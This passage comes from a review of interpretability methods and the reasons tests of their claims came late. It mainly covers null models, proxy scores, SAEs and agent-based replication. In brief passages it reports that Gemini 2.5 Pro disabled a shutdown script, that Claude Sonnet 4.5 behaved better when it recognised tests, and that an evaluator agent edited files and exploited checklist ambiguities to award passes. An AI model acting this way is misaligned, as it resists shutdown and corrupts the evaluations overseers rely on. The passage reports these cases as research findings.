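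The lack of ground truth explains why disputes continued after the tests better than it explains why the tests came late. When attention and gradients rank the words of a review differently, there is no independent way to tell which ranking is wrong, so both sides can keep their view.

### Several explanations that fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the deeper problem is non-identifiability, meaning the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. It identifies two sources. Underspecification mainly affects methods that only observe a network, such as probes and SAEs, because many different models can fit the same observations. Overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene, because a network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone.

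The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A and B to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who switches off B sees no change and may conclude that A is the mechanism. A colleague who switches off A has equally good evidence for B. The two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to prefer either. However, setting A to 1 makes the output 1 even when X is 0, which would not happen if B were the whole mechanism. Setting B to 1 rules out A as the whole mechanism in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both.

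Real language models have similar redundancy. The paper cites McGrath and colleagues' work on the "hydra effect", in which removing an apparently important component changes little because other components compensate.

In causal tracing, the effect of restoring a particular activation has one correct value, but the fact may have no single location, since edits at almost every layer could change the answer. Attention and CCS are underspecified because many sets of attention weights give the same prediction and many probes reach the same loss.

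For SAEs, the evidence includes experiments by Leask and colleagues, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026). About a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which on its own could mean that a larger dictionary finds more concepts. But latents from the larger SAE could also be broken down into combinations of latents from the smaller one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each latent is a basic unit of the model's computation.

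Guided Backpropagation fits the pattern less well. Its maps barely depend on the upper layers because of how the method computes them, so it measures the wrong thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this as a separate kind of failure, a mismatch between what a method measures and what the claim is about.

Non-identifiability can delay a test because a non-identifiable claim passes every check that only tests whether the explanation fits. Burns and colleagues could have added more datasets of the same kind and obtained more encouraging results. Researchers find the problem only when they look for a second explanation, and they have little reason to do so once they have a good one.

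### Networks that have learned nothing

One way to look for a second explanation is to run the same analysis on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops its example of BERT with random weights into a statistical test. For film-review sentiment, the researchers trained probes on each layer of the ordinary BERT and on each layer of 100 copies with fresh random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

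p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven copies matched the trained network, the p-value would be 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it comes from the words themselves.

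Comparison with random layers can also support the original claim. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations for their names. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contained.

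Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the same kind of comparison for SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of those models. In some of the randomized versions, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance.

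They then scored 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples. The language model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activated the latent. For the largest model studied, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance for a control in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so the procedure did not give everything a high score.

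Many latents in the random networks responded to only one token or a handful of tokens, which makes an accurate description easy to write. Latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A simple measure of this range showed a difference that did not appear in the interpretability score. Heap and colleagues note that the SAEs may have described the random networks faithfully, since a random network still preserves some structure in its input.

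Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues had already compared trained and random one-layer transformers in 2023, and that automatic interpretability scores separated the two well. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks when the models were small, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The founding study of SAEs had therefore included a sensible control, but this early test did not expose the problem because its reassuring result did not carry over to larger models.

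### Scores that a false claim can earn

The interpretability score and reconstruction are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for something that nobody can measure directly. In the simpler of two experiments with artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE that explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features.

Proxies contributed to the delay in all five cases. Each was a result that could occur even if the claim about the network's computation were false. Attention weights agreed with human intuition, and Guided Backpropagation gave clear pictures of the right object. Edits guided by the average tracing result worked, CCS probes were accurate, and SAE latents had sensible labels. These results were still worth reporting, and successful edits are useful whatever they show about storage.

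Lin and Liu found a similar substitution when they examined ten interpretability papers, including those by Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues. None of the ten had a section on its assumptions. Five used a score, such as faithfulness or interpretability, to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that would connect the two. Three more did this in part. The two that kept the score and the claim separate were both mainly critiques of existing methods.

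Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts show that prominent papers do this but not how common it is. In a second audit, two independent coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. But they saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, where such a section would be unlikely to appear.

Proxies probably delayed tests by making them seem unnecessary. A reader who sees a table of high scores may reasonably assume somebody has checked the claim. This is the only proposed cause that easily fits every case, but it is also the broadest.

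### Little reward for a strong baseline

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field gives researchers little reason to compare their methods with simpler ones. Reviewers can accept a paper for a new method alone and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to do better than older ones on an established benchmark. Interpretability has had few benchmarks that everyone accepts, so a researcher could publish a method without comparing it with the strongest alternative.

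*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that checking a hypothesis about a network takes a lot of time and mental effort. It also warns that researchers who choose their own demonstrations may develop methods that work only on simple tasks and in the best conditions.

There is little direct evidence on how much these incentives matter. Orgad and colleagues report that reviewers for a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability flagged 21.8% of submissions as not actionable enough. That figure concerns practical usefulness, which is related to the use of strong baselines but not the same. Orgad and colleagues also say that mainstream machine learning has the same incentive problems. The metric-learning papers show that having a benchmark doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers can copy a weak baseline from one paper to the next. Incentives may therefore explain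 why testing is slow in machine learning generally, but they give less reason to expect it to be slower in interpretability.

The histories of the tests offer some indirect support for this explanation. Several of the people who ran them, including Farquhar and colleagues and two of the teams that tested SAEs, had hoped the method would work. They needed it to do something, so they had more reason to find out whether it could than a team that only wants to display what its method finds. The evidence is a few teams' accounts of their own motives, but the explanation fits the timing of the SAE tests better than the lack of a ground truth does.

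### "Encodes", "stores" and the three rungs

A claim can also go untested because it is too vague. Leavitt and Morcos give the example "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function". A feature-selective neuron responds to a particular feature, such as curves, and a DNN is a deep neural network. No experiment could contradict this claim, because "foundation" implies no particular result. A stronger version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and will reduce it more when the neurons are more selective. It also states a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, in which case removing such a direction should do more damage than removing the selective neurons.

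*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that attention heatmaps often work as descriptive aids rather than testable claims. To test whether attention explains a model's prediction, Jain and Wallace first had to work out what that claim implied, such as that very different attention weights should give a different output. Wiegreffe and Pinter then objected that an explanation doesn't have to meet this requirement. Someone has to work out such implications before anyone can run a test, and the original researchers can always reject them.

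The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, which compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, placed both on Pearl's three rungs of causal evidence:

| Rung | Question | Typical method | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B occur together? | Linear probe | "correlates with", "predicts" |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
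| Counterfactual | Would changing A have changed B in this particular case? | Tests of whether a component is necessary or the only one | "encodes", "stores", "the circuit" |

Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than their method (95% interval 44% to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high, such as when a paper says a patching result found "the circuit". Another 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high, such as when a paper treats a probe result as evidence of what a model "encodes". The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so the need to be brief does not explain the mismatch.

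The main annotator was the language model Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers checked 43 of the 186 claims against the original papers and found that 84% needed no correction. They then gave all 186 to seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again with a fixed prompt. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, and was 42% in the second run of Claude Opus 4.5. The models' agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. All seven agreed on only about a third of the claims.

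The interval of 44% to 63% therefore understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for the choice of papers but not for the choice of annotator, which made a larger difference. The estimate also depends on the coding rules. The study's codebook puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The lower estimate of 47% excludes gaps that rest only on conventional verbs or on the word "the".

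Joshi and colleagues warn against treating strong wording as a sign of unreliable findings. One paper they describe but don't name supports this warning. It claims to have fully worked out an algorithm that a network had learned, and several groups have since replicated its findings. Their study measures what a reader could take a sentence to mean, even if a paper qualifies that sentence elsewhere.

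Wording matters more for causal tracing than for the other four cases. The pilot gives "stores" as an example of a word that goes beyond what tracing and editing can establish, and that word led readers to expect that tracing would show where to edit. Burns and colleagues described what CCS finds more cautiously, yet the main tests of the two claims took about equally long to appear. Two cases prove little, but they give no sign that careful wording leads to earlier tests.

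### Whether the tests were possible at the start

The delays would need no further explanation if the tests had required tools that did not yet exist. For each claim, the table gives a test that takes little effort and lists what a researcher would have needed to run it.

| Claim | Cheap test | What it needed | When that was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights explain predictions | Shuffle the weights and see whether the output changes | A trained model with attention | As soon as such models existed |
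| Guided Backpropagation shows what a network responds to | Draw the map for a network with random weights | The same network before training | From the start |
| Causal tracing shows where to edit | Edit each fact at several layers and compare the results with its tracing effects | Tracing, an editing method and a set of facts | In the original paper |
| CCS finds what a model knows | Add a random word to each text | The original method and data | From the start |
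| SAE latents are good units for understanding and control | Compare them with a linear probe on the same task | Labelled data and an SAE | In 2023 for small models, August 2024 for larger open ones |

The saliency test was particularly simple. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures, but Leavitt and Morcos point out that random weights and an ordinary rank correlation were enough to support most of the Adebayo team's conclusions. Every network has random weights before training, so anyone who trained a network already had access to the null model.

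Testing causal tracing took more work, since Hase and colleagues needed 5,868 edits for a single editing method. But Meng and colleagues already had the tools, and would mainly have needed more computing time to compare tracing with editing for each fact.

SAEs are a partial exception, because part of the delay in testing them seems to have been technical. Researchers could have compared latents with probes on small models in 2023. But recognising harmful requests requires a fairly capable model, and outside researchers had no large collection of SAEs for such models before Gemma Scope.

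A test that is easy to run may still be hard to think of. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the use of random networks as a control for probes to 2018, several years after the claims about attention and Guided Backpropagation. The 2009 neuroscience experiment with the salmon was based on a similar idea, but few people working on image classifiers in 2014 would have had it in mind. By 2022 the idea was well known, and the recent claims were tested sooner. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain some of the older delays, but it cannot explain why a year passed before anyone added a random word to the CCS data.

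For four of the five claims, the tests were possible, so technical limits alone do not explain the delay. More likely, good scores and convincing examples left people with little sense that a test was missing. The evidence for this is circumstantial, since researchers seldom record why they did not run an experiment.

### Exploration and ordinary progress

Some researchers would deny that the tests came late. The fullest defence of exploratory work is Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), a note by the interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn. They argue that young sciences begin with observations and become quantitative as they mature. For example, biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells.

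On this view, demanding a decisive test too early can do harm. A test usually compares a few known hypotheses, and in a new field the right one may not be among them. A nineteenth-century physicist could have tested every available theory of how the Sun produces its energy without considering nuclear reactions. Olah and Jermyn also warn that a rigorously measured score is of little use if it does not track the property of interest. Their team once tried a change to SAE training that looked promising in the summary statistics, but when they inspected the latents, they found that the statistics were misleading.

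Olah and Jermyn therefore propose another way to recognise a real finding, which they call the signal of structure. Some patterns are too complex to be noise or a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawings of cells seen through a microscope were convincing without statistics. But the structure must not come from another source, and Olah and Jermyn concede that some saliency maps fail this condition because they mostly reflect the original image. Meeting their standard for exploratory work thus requires the same kind of control that Adebayo and colleagues used.

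Critics of the field accept part of this defence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not apply its demands to work that aims to generate hypotheses, and Orgad and colleagues call exploratory research essential. The five cases also look like ordinary progress, since several of the methods remained useful for narrower purposes, and first claims in any science tend to be broader than the versions that survive.

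The defence is strongest for the SAE papers of 2023 and 2024, which presented striking examples and left many questions open. It is weaker when researchers offer explanations to people who will act on them, as Choi and colleagues did when they called their attention-based model of patient records clinically interpretable. It also does not explain why exploratory papers so often left out controls that would have taken little work, since Bricken and colleagues included one in their own exploratory paper.

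## Ways to make the tests come sooner

To make such controls routine, researchers have proposed repeating each analysis on an untrained network, trying methods on systems whose workings are already known, judging methods by how well they do on practical tasks, and having AI agents check published work. Nobody has measured whether any of these makes tests come sooner. But researchers have tried each one, and the five cases give some idea of which problems each would have caught.

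### The same analysis on an untrained network

Suppose a probe reads the sentiment of film reviews from a network's activations with 80% accuracy, 30 points better than guessing. A paper might conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment. The researcher then gives the same network random weights, trains a new probe on its activations and gets 72%. Random layers preserve enough information about the words in a review for the probe to tell "dreadful" from "delightful". Since 22 of the 30 points can be obtained without training the network, the result supports only the much smaller claim that training made sentiment somewhat easier to read.

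Even the last 8 points could be luck, because random networks differ from one another. Suppose the researcher tries 20 sets of random weights and two of them reach 80%. The formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* then gives a p-value of (1 + 2)/(20 + 1) = 0.14, so the trained network is not clearly better than the random ones. If none reached 80%, the p-value would be 1/21, just under 0.05. The test is valid with any number of random networks, so a researcher with little computing time can stop at 20.

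The paper lists several other null models, which suit different questions:

| Null model | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| Trained word vectors, random layers | Do the layers add anything to what the words already carry? |
| One block with random weights | Does the finding depend on what that block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Are individual neurons special, or would any set of directions do? |
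| Shuffled labels | Could the method fit any labels equally well? |
| A partly trained network | Did the finding appear only later in training? |

The null model has to match the claim being tested. A linear probe does about as well on rotated activations as on the originals, because rotating its weights in the same way cancels the change. Rotation is therefore a useful control for claims that single neurons have meanings, but not for linear probes. Compute is rarely an obstacle, since rotating the activations, shuffling the labels or randomizing one block requires no retraining of the network and at most one extra pass through it for each text.

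Researchers have routinely used null models for longer with saliency maps than with other interpretability methods, and the results are mixed. They now habitually run the weight-randomization test, but few methods fail it, and some researchers have mistaken passing it for evidence that a map is faithful. The null model also has to be the right size, since Bricken and colleagues' reassuring comparison with a random network did not hold for larger models.

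Testing Guided Backpropagation on an untrained network would have exposed its problem on the first day. The same test would not have helped with causal tracing, because a network with random weights doesn't produce a correct answer to restore, such as the location of the Space Needle. It also would not have revealed that CCS can follow an inserted word, because that required a control on the data instead.

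### Systems with known answers

Researchers can also test a method on a system whose answer they already know. In the simplest version, they generate activations from known directions without using a network, as Korznikov and colleagues did for SAEs. A small network trained to check whether brackets balance is closer to a real model, and researchers can sometimes work out its whole algorithm. A model organism is closer still. It is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to have some property, such as a hidden goal.

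As these systems become more realistic, researchers know less about them. They know exactly which directions went into an artificial activation, but when a model organism has been trained towards a hidden goal, they usually don't know which activations carry it. In the unlearning studies that confined new facts to chosen weights, researchers used a real language model and knew where the facts were stored, but the facts were stored in an unnatural way.

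Tests with known answers are especially good at exposing bad measurements. For example, Chanin's perfect SAE revealed a faulty benchmark, and nobody could have built a perfect SAE for a real language model.

Success in an artificial setting is weaker evidence than failure. If a method misses features in data that exactly fit its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it on messier data. But a method can do well because the setting is easy, as Korznikov and colleagues suspect TopK SAEs did. The two-unit network in the previous section has a similar limit, because the people who built it knew which interventions to try. In a large model, a backup mechanism may act only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes it as an open problem to find the interventions that would reveal such a mechanism.

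*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raises the same concern. The team values model organisms because their answers are known, but does not recommend starting open-ended research with them, or with toy models or very small language models, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that other models lack. Its example of a good but imperfect test is the auditing exercise in which investigators looked for a model's hidden goal. The investigators could search the training documents, and a small share of these were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search. The team doubts that this would work on a real case.

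### Judging methods by practical tasks

The post's main argument is that researchers should measure progress with "proxy tasks". A proxy task has a clear result and stands in for a goal that nobody can test directly, such as controlling future models. It can be an application or a prediction. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with them.

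The team's main evidence is its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The researchers write that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. New designs lowered the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low it had to be or what a lower error would make possible. They learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests. They made this judgment in hindsight, after they had changed course, but it fits the dates, since the practical tests changed their priorities more than a year of better reconstruction scores did.

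They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one of their studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after learning that it would be shut down before it finished solving mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they never needed to look inside the network. Starting with simple methods also provides a baseline from the beginning, whereas strong baselines for SAEs arrived more than a year after the first claims.

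The team also gives exploratory projects about two weeks to show promise and advises against extending that period more than once. Researchers then look for a task that can validate what they found. This limits the lag more directly than any of the other proposals. The weakness is that the post explicitly allows researchers to choose the task after seeing their results. A task chosen that way can show that a finding is useful for something, but researchers are likely to pick one that suits the finding.

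Some researchers think such deadlines would do harm. One reader objected in a comment on the post that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The post acknowledges that undirected work may produce the most important insights and says that part of the field should pursue it. It also reports that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which it describes as unusually good at exploratory work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the work.

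### What success on a task leaves open

Joshi and colleagues, who ran the pilot study of claim wording, reply that success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if the evidence rules out rival explanations. A rival explanation is another account of what the method found that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, which a magnet can do but repeatedly looking at the filings or weighing them cannot.

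The Google DeepMind post gives the example of a lie detector that might respond only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without announcing it. More examples of the same kind would raise confidence in the detector without showing whether it detects lying or only admissions of lying, while testing it on a few unannounced lies would show which.

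A more serious example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the post's leading case of useful interpretability. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for test awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. This suggests that the model behaves worse when it does not think it is being tested, but the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could itself have caused the misbehaviour. The DeepMind team doubts that it did but acknowledges that researchers have to check.

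CCS is the clearest of the five cases in which a practical task was not enough to reveal the problem. It answered yes-or-no questions well until Farquhar and colleagues made something else in the text more prominent than truth. A practical task did reveal the problems with causal tracing and SAEs.

How much a researcher has to rule out depends on how the finding will be used. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier needs only a representation in which the two classes can be separated. Steering requires isolating the group of directions that belongs to a concept, and editing knowledge requires isolating individual elements.

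Their own main example is less convincing. They write that the failure of SAE probes on shifted data can be predicted by asking whether the training data singled out the right features. But they wrote this after Kantamneni and colleagues had published the failure, and Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite before running their own experiment. Using the theory to predict the next failure before anyone observes it would be stronger evidence.

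In practice the two sides want similar things. The DeepMind team tells researchers to keep asking how a task could diverge from the goal and to test on different data. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to write down their assumptions first, which is more demanding but gives critics something specific to challenge. Both approaches still need baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no null model. In *AxBench*, word counts served as that null model.

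### Agents that rerun the experiments

If people are slow to check one another's work, AI agents might do some of it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested this in February 2026 with MechEvalAgent, a group of agents built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The agents read a study's report, run its code and fill in a pass-or-fail checklist with three parts:

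- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the recorded results, and whether the study justifies its choices and reports uncertainty.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and does what the study describes, and whether a fresh run gives results within 5% of the original.
- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds for at least one example on a new model and on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

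The agent that repeats the experiments can't see the original report, so it can't copy its conclusions. A separate agent compares the two sets of results.

Bai and colleagues applied this to 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of them, half by replicating known findings and half by investigating open questions. The other 10 were published human projects, including ROME, the paper that introduced causal tracing. Three coauthors filled in the same checklists by hand, each working alone on a share of the projects.

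The agents caught 67 of the 87 failures that the humans found and reported 51 more. They took about an hour per human project, compared with 3.35 hours for a person. Overall agreement was above 80%, but this is less informative because roughly three-quarters of the checks ended in a pass, so an evaluator that passed everything would also have agreed with the humans most of the time. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agents from running code, agreement fell to about 45%.

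Some of the additional problems were real and hard to spot by reading the reports. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a proposed mechanism, while the rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. Another report concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a known mechanism, although the components it had identified retained −4.2% of the model's performance on the task. Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent reproduced the published conclusion from its training.

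Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but that figure needs some care. The checks include whether code is needlessly repeated, and humans and agents agreed on that item only 30% to 40% of the time. Each project also went through three runs, and a failure in any one counted. Under a majority vote, more checks passed and agreement with the humans rose to 89.4%.

In early runs, an evaluator agent sometimes changed the source files so that it could award a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. It also tended to avoid negative verdicts by using ambiguities in the checklist. Both habits make a weak study look better.

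### Testing a claim without the paper

An agent that starts from the original code may repeat the original mistake. In *Mechanist* (August 2026), Wang, Fang and colleagues set a harder task. Mechanist is a system of agents with a library of 32 interpretability methods, meant mainly for making new discoveries about AI models. To measure its reliability, they gave it one claim from each of 16 recent papers but withheld the papers and their code, so it had to design and run its own experiments. They gave Claude Code and AI Scientist the same task.

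Three human experts scored the attempts. Mechanist received 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis, ahead of both other systems on all four. It scored 90.3% on models that handle images as well as text but only 67.4% on safety. AI models that judged the same attempts also ranked Mechanist first, by smaller margins.

AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing software and unusual file layouts, and ended with little more than a minimal program that ran. Claude Code handled those problems but took two shortcuts, either of which could make a true claim look false: in one experiment it substituted a different steering method for the one required, and it used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data.

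These percentages measure how well each system carried out its experiments, not how many of the 16 claims held up. The scoring also favors agreement. Under one criterion, a system's interpretation must be consistent with the original paper, or the system must give a plausible reason for the difference. A system that correctly finds a claim to be false therefore needs an explanation that a system confirming the claim does not. Withholding the paper is not a complete safeguard either, since a model may have been trained on it.

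Agreement with a published explanation is a doubtful standard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examined an agent that designs its own experiments and found that its apparent agreement with human explanations hid deeper problems. Such an agent's answers can vary a lot from run to run, and there is often no clear ground truth for deciding which is right.

### Checking the number and checking the claim

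Rerunning the code can show that it produces the reported number, but not whether that number supports the claim, which was the deciding question in the five cases.

| Claim | What a rerun would have confirmed | What the test had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights explain predictions | The heatmaps and the model's accuracy | Can very different weights give the same prediction? |
| Guided Backpropagation shows what a network responds to | Clear pictures of the object | Does the picture change when the network or the chosen neuron does? |
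| Causal tracing shows where to edit | Large average effects in the middle layers | Does a fact's tracing effect predict where its edit works? |
| CCS finds what a model knows | 71.2% accuracy | Does the probe follow truth or whatever stands out? |
| SAE latents are good units for understanding and control | Latents that are easier to read than neurons | Do they beat simpler methods at a task? |

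The critics mostly accepted the original numbers. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS worked on ordinary film reviews, and Hase and colleagues did not dispute the tracing measurements. Bricken and colleagues' SAE paper included an outside replication, but the main practical tests came 15 to 17 months later. Rerunning the original experiments sooner would probably have made all five claims look safer. Faster reruns could have helped more in metric learning, where later papers copied old scores.

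Agents can check claims as well as numbers when the right control is available. In one AI-written study of how a model handles unanswerable questions, MechEvalAgent noticed that removing the supposedly important components had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random ones. The human judge had written only that the justification was insufficient. But the study already included this comparison, so the agent only had to read it correctly.

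Many of the missing controls in the five cases were equally simple. An agent could shuffle attention weights or add a random word to every text in minutes. Thinking of the rival explanation that makes a control worth running is harder. Mechanist's 83.3% for experimental design partly reflects this skill, since the judges considered whether each system, given only the claim, had included appropriate controls. But the score also covers the choice of methods and metrics, so it doesn't measure how often the agents found the control that mattered.
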